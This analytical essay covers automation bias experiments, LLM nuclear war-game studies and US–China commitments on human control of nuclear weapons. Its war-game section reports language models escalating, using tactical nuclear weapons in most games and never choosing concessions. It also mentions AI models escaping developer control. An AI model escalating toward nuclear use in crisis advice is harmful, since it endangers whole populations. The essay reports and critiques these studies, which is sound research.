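Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's output when it is reliable, is called algorithm aversion. Both errors have led to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after an automated aid made an error in an organisation that defaulted to its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, on Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly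 identified as civilian.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly attributed the recommendation to an AI or a human analyst and described it as either extensively tested or still in testing.

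They switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to switch after the AI's advice, at 25%, compared with 20% of those with the least background and 16% of those with the most. People followed the human adviser more often than the AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing. Some of the advice was correct, so switching did not always mean that a person had been misled.

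In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those with correct advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In the rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. Training may explain the gap, though the experiment cannot prove it.

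Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. That figure looks inflated, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with advice, which is close to the 516 they count. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.

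These experiments show that people sometimes defer to a machine, and that how often they do so varies with the person and with what they know about the system. They can't show how often a president would defer in a nuclear decision. The cadets were earning a little course credit, had a guide to check against and committed to an answer before hearing the machine's, whereas a president would probably hear the machine's assessment first. The design also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Filtering would produce errors of this kind.

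Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. That is sensible if the testing is good. But nobody can test a warning system on a real nuclear attack, so its reputation would depend on simulations and on years without incident.

### War games between language models

Other research has language models play the leaders instead of humans. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight agents played countries through a fourteen-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All eight ran on the same language model, and the researchers tested several models in turn. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military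 AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear escalation was rare.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games, with 329 turns in all, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved simultaneously, and an accident rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

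| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column contains three cases, and only Gemini's was a deliberate choice. The accident rule produced both of GPT-5.2's cases, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

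Later work suggests that such results shift easily. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes a model's decisions, so its own tests repeat each question and shuffle the order of the answers.

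All this is weak evidence about real command systems. Payne's models played heads of state, a role no government proposes to give them, and the software that sorts satellite data need not be a chatbot. The game's design also affected how the models played. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and a nuclear strike could win a game outright, while the models had no cities or families to lose. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, since rerunning a game can change its outcome.

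The results are relevant to machine recommendations. A staff officer who asked a chatbot to draft options in a crisis could get different advice depending on the wording, the language or the mention of a deadline, and a model that seemed restrained in a relaxed test might be less restrained under time pressure. But the war games included no human who could refuse the advice, and participants in the aircraft experiments had almost nothing at stake. A test closer to a real launch decision would give experienced officers an AI's assessment, conflicting data from a second sensor and a few minutes to respond.

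## From the Biden–Xi affirmation to a binding commitment

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said publicly that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, so breaking one would embarrass a government but would not violate international law. A binding commitment, normally a treaty, would create a legal obligation.

### From the 2022 pledge to Lima

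The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France is the earliest of these promises. It is also the most detailed, since it covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The three countries are allies, so their pledge did not test whether rivals could agree.

The United States and China began with talks about AI in general. Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, and their governments then agreed to hold a dialogue. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and global governance, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News.

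Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, according to the White House, they agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The affirmation appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI. In the next sentence, the leaders stress that militaries should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Taken alone, the affirmation would apply equally to a crude automatic trigger without AI. That breadth is useful because nobody could escape the commitment by arguing that a piece of software doesn't count as AI.

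The Chinese account closely matches the White House's. In an October 2026 summary of almost three years of diplomacy, CCTV News reported that the leaders had confirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In the White House account, the leaders also stressed the need to consider the potential risks carefully. CCTV left this out, but its summary was only a few lines long, so the omission probably means little.

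Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made such a statement before. According to the White House transcript, a reporter pointed out that China had refused a few months earlier to join a document from a meeting in Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. The reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan wouldn't explain China's reasoning and said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

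Sullivan made modest claims for the Lima affirmation. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. He placed the affirmation in the second group and would not predict further steps. He saw its value in the agreement itself, since neither government had to change how it ran its forces.

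### What the Lima affirmation leaves undefined

Neither leader defined "control", so a president who merely approved a machine's recommendation after a thirty-second briefing might satisfy the affirmation.

The affirmation covers only the decision to *use* nuclear weapons. Other dangerous decisions come earlier, such as raising alert levels or ordering bomber crews to start their engines, as a controller did during the false alarm of June 1980. An adversary who saw such preparations might start its own. Letting a machine order them would not obviously breach the Lima wording.

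The affirmation's wording also does not cover decision support, so software could filter warning data or draft strike options without breaching it. The 2022 pledge is broader, but China did not join it.

The affirmation also does not specify which human must be in control. President Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders would have satisfied it, because the commanders were human. The Soviet Perimeter system might have satisfied it too.

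Biden and Xi offered no way to check compliance, and neither promised to report anything to the other. They spoke of the need to "maintain" human control, which implies that both countries already had it.

Russia took no part in the Lima affirmation or the 2022 pledge, and a US–China agreement would not restrain it. This is a large gap because the recorded false alarms all involved American or Soviet warning systems, and the United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch. The Science and Security Board reported in 2025 that Russia may also be planning to put AI into its nuclear command.

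### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the Lima agreement, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." CCTV's history of the talks lists no further exchange on AI until May 2026, when Trump visited China. The presidents then agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

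In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) repeats that phrase without mentioning the 2024 Geneva meeting. The dialogue was the first held under the two countries' trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts. Trade and finance officials can set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they do not run early-warning systems or nuclear forces.

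Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and their governments emphasised different things afterwards. Lonergan quotes the Chinese account that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can work together against its misuse. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which show that China confirmed both plans but kept the word "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, while Beijing expected it "in" November.

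Lonergan thinks the Chinese phrase about human control echoes the Lima affirmation. The echo is faint, because the September phrase covers AI as a whole and does not mention nuclear weapons, while the Lima affirmation concerned only the decision to use them. Lonergan also notes that China sees AI as a risk to the ruling party's security as well as to international security. For Beijing, "human control" may therefore include aims unrelated to nuclear weapons.

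In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the incident channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, had told Chinese television in early October that he understood the channel was already running.

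It is also unclear what would count as an incident. CCTV retold a September 2026 CNN report about an American patrol on the high seas. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the military began preparing to board the ship on suspicion that it carried nuclear material. An officer then rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped write it. A channel designed for models that escape their developers' control might not cover an ordinary error like this one. Yet a false report that commanders believe seems more likely to cause a nuclear crisis than a chatbot seizing a launch system.

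The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the report by China's state news agency, says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It says Trump listed "super intelligence" beside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for what both call "strategic stability", but the report does not mention nuclear weapons or a session of the AI dialogue. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes had described the talks as still due. Neither side's account of Shenzhen makes clear whether officials held a separate exchange before the end of the month.

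Bessent presented the outcome as a larger success. He told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover a nuclear strike, but a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it, for instance by passing on a machine's order. The claim also rests on Bessent's word, since the Chinese report attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and does not apply it to the military. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

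| Occasion | Whose commitment or account | What humans should control | Names nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes |
| Lima, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | China's account | AI in general | Not in the passage on AI |
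| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account | AI in general | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's account | Major military operations, in which a human must be "involved" | No |

The promises have become broader and less precise. Chinese state television was still citing the Lima affirmation in October 2026 as part of the record between the two countries, which suggests that Beijing has not disowned it. An American official who wanted to hold China to a promise about nuclear weapons would still have to rely on the Biden administration's text.

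### The case for smaller steps

Lonergan treats the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control. They would not slow either country's work on AI or alter the balance of power between the two, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

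This approach suits two governments that want to lead in military AI but also fear its dangers. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A government can act on that fear by agreeing to share warnings, without giving up any capability it thinks its rival might acquire.

The Cold War hotline is the obvious precedent. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva in June 1963 to set up a telegraph link, which opened that August. Neither government needed to inspect the other's equipment, because each could see whether messages arrived.

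An AI incident channel would share that advantage, but it would work best for problems a government already knows it has. Officers who believed a false warning would not know there was an incident to report. They might still use the channel to ask whether the other side had launched anything, but this would help only if the channel reached someone who knew and the officers trusted the answer, so a line between finance ministries would be of little use.

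Other proposals go beyond sharing warnings. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Agreeing on such steps would be harder than agreeing to talk, because negotiators would have to specify which uses are unacceptable. If Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association is right that a human in the loop is not enough, an agreement would also have to cover the systems that inform a president.

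### Would a binding rule work better?

A treaty is attractive partly because negotiators would have to settle what "human control" means. Two presidents can affirm the phrase while each has a different arrangement in mind, but lawyers drafting an obligation would ask whether it covers a merged sensor display or an AI-written strike option. Governments can still write vague treaties, though, and nonbinding statements also vary in precision. The 2022 pledge is more exact than the Lima affirmation, although neither is binding.

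A better argument for a treaty is that it would last longer. Sullivan could not promise that the next administration would honour what Biden had agreed two months before leaving office. A ratified treaty would bind Biden's successor until the United States withdrew or the treaty expired. But treaties do expire, and New START was about to when the Bulletin issued its 2026 statement.

Verification is the hardest problem. Treaties that limit missiles work because missiles and silos are large enough for satellites to photograph and inspectors to count. Software is harder to inspect. Two command systems could look identical from outside even if only one waits for an officer's approval, and an operator could change that setting after the inspectors left. A thorough inspection would require access to the code and the warning data it uses. No nuclear power is likely to grant that access, because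 a rival could use it to learn how to blind the system or feed it false signs of an attack.

Inspectors might be able to check procedures instead. A host country could let them watch a launch exercise and see that two officers must turn their keys. This would show that the country has a launch procedure that requires people, but inspectors could not rule out a separate automatic one.

The value of an unverifiable rule depends on how much a country would gain by cheating. A government confident that its submarines would survive a first strike gains almost nothing by secretly letting a machine fire its weapons, and it would bear the risk of a malfunction itself. It therefore gives up little by promising not to do so. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to cheat. That fear led Soviet planners to build Perimeter, and a treaty without inspections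 would not remove it.

Governments would be more tempted to cheat on limits to AI decision support than on a ban on machines ordering a launch, because faster and fuller analysis of sensor data is a military advantage. Militaries also want the freedom to use tools whose value they don't yet know. Some of those tools might reduce false alarms, so a treaty that banned AI from warning systems entirely could make a mistaken launch more likely. Governments could most easily accept a ban on machines ordering a launch, but that is the arrangement they least intend to build. Limits on decision support might change what they do, but would be much harder to define and check.

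Some sceptics add that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. Perry World House considers this obstacle overstated, which seems right for a rule about launch authority. Neither the 2022 pledge nor the Lima affirmation depends on a particular kind of software, and a requirement that a person must give the order would not need rewriting whenever a company released a new model. The objection is stronger against a list of permitted decision-support tools, which could be out of date before negotiations ended.

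The United States and China also disagree about where to negotiate. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry, asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said it wanted the UN to be the main channel. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A treaty confined to nuclear launch would be far narrower than the regulation Trump rejected, but it would still need a forum that includes Russia and that both the United States and China accept.

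A more precise political commitment looks like the most practical next step. China and Russia could adopt the 2022 wording on actions that inform a nuclear decision, and all the parties could then explain what they think it requires. They might promise, for example, that officers can always see satellite and radar data separately from an AI's summary. Nobody could fully verify that promise either, but it would let each government ask the others a specific question, which the phrase "human control" does not.
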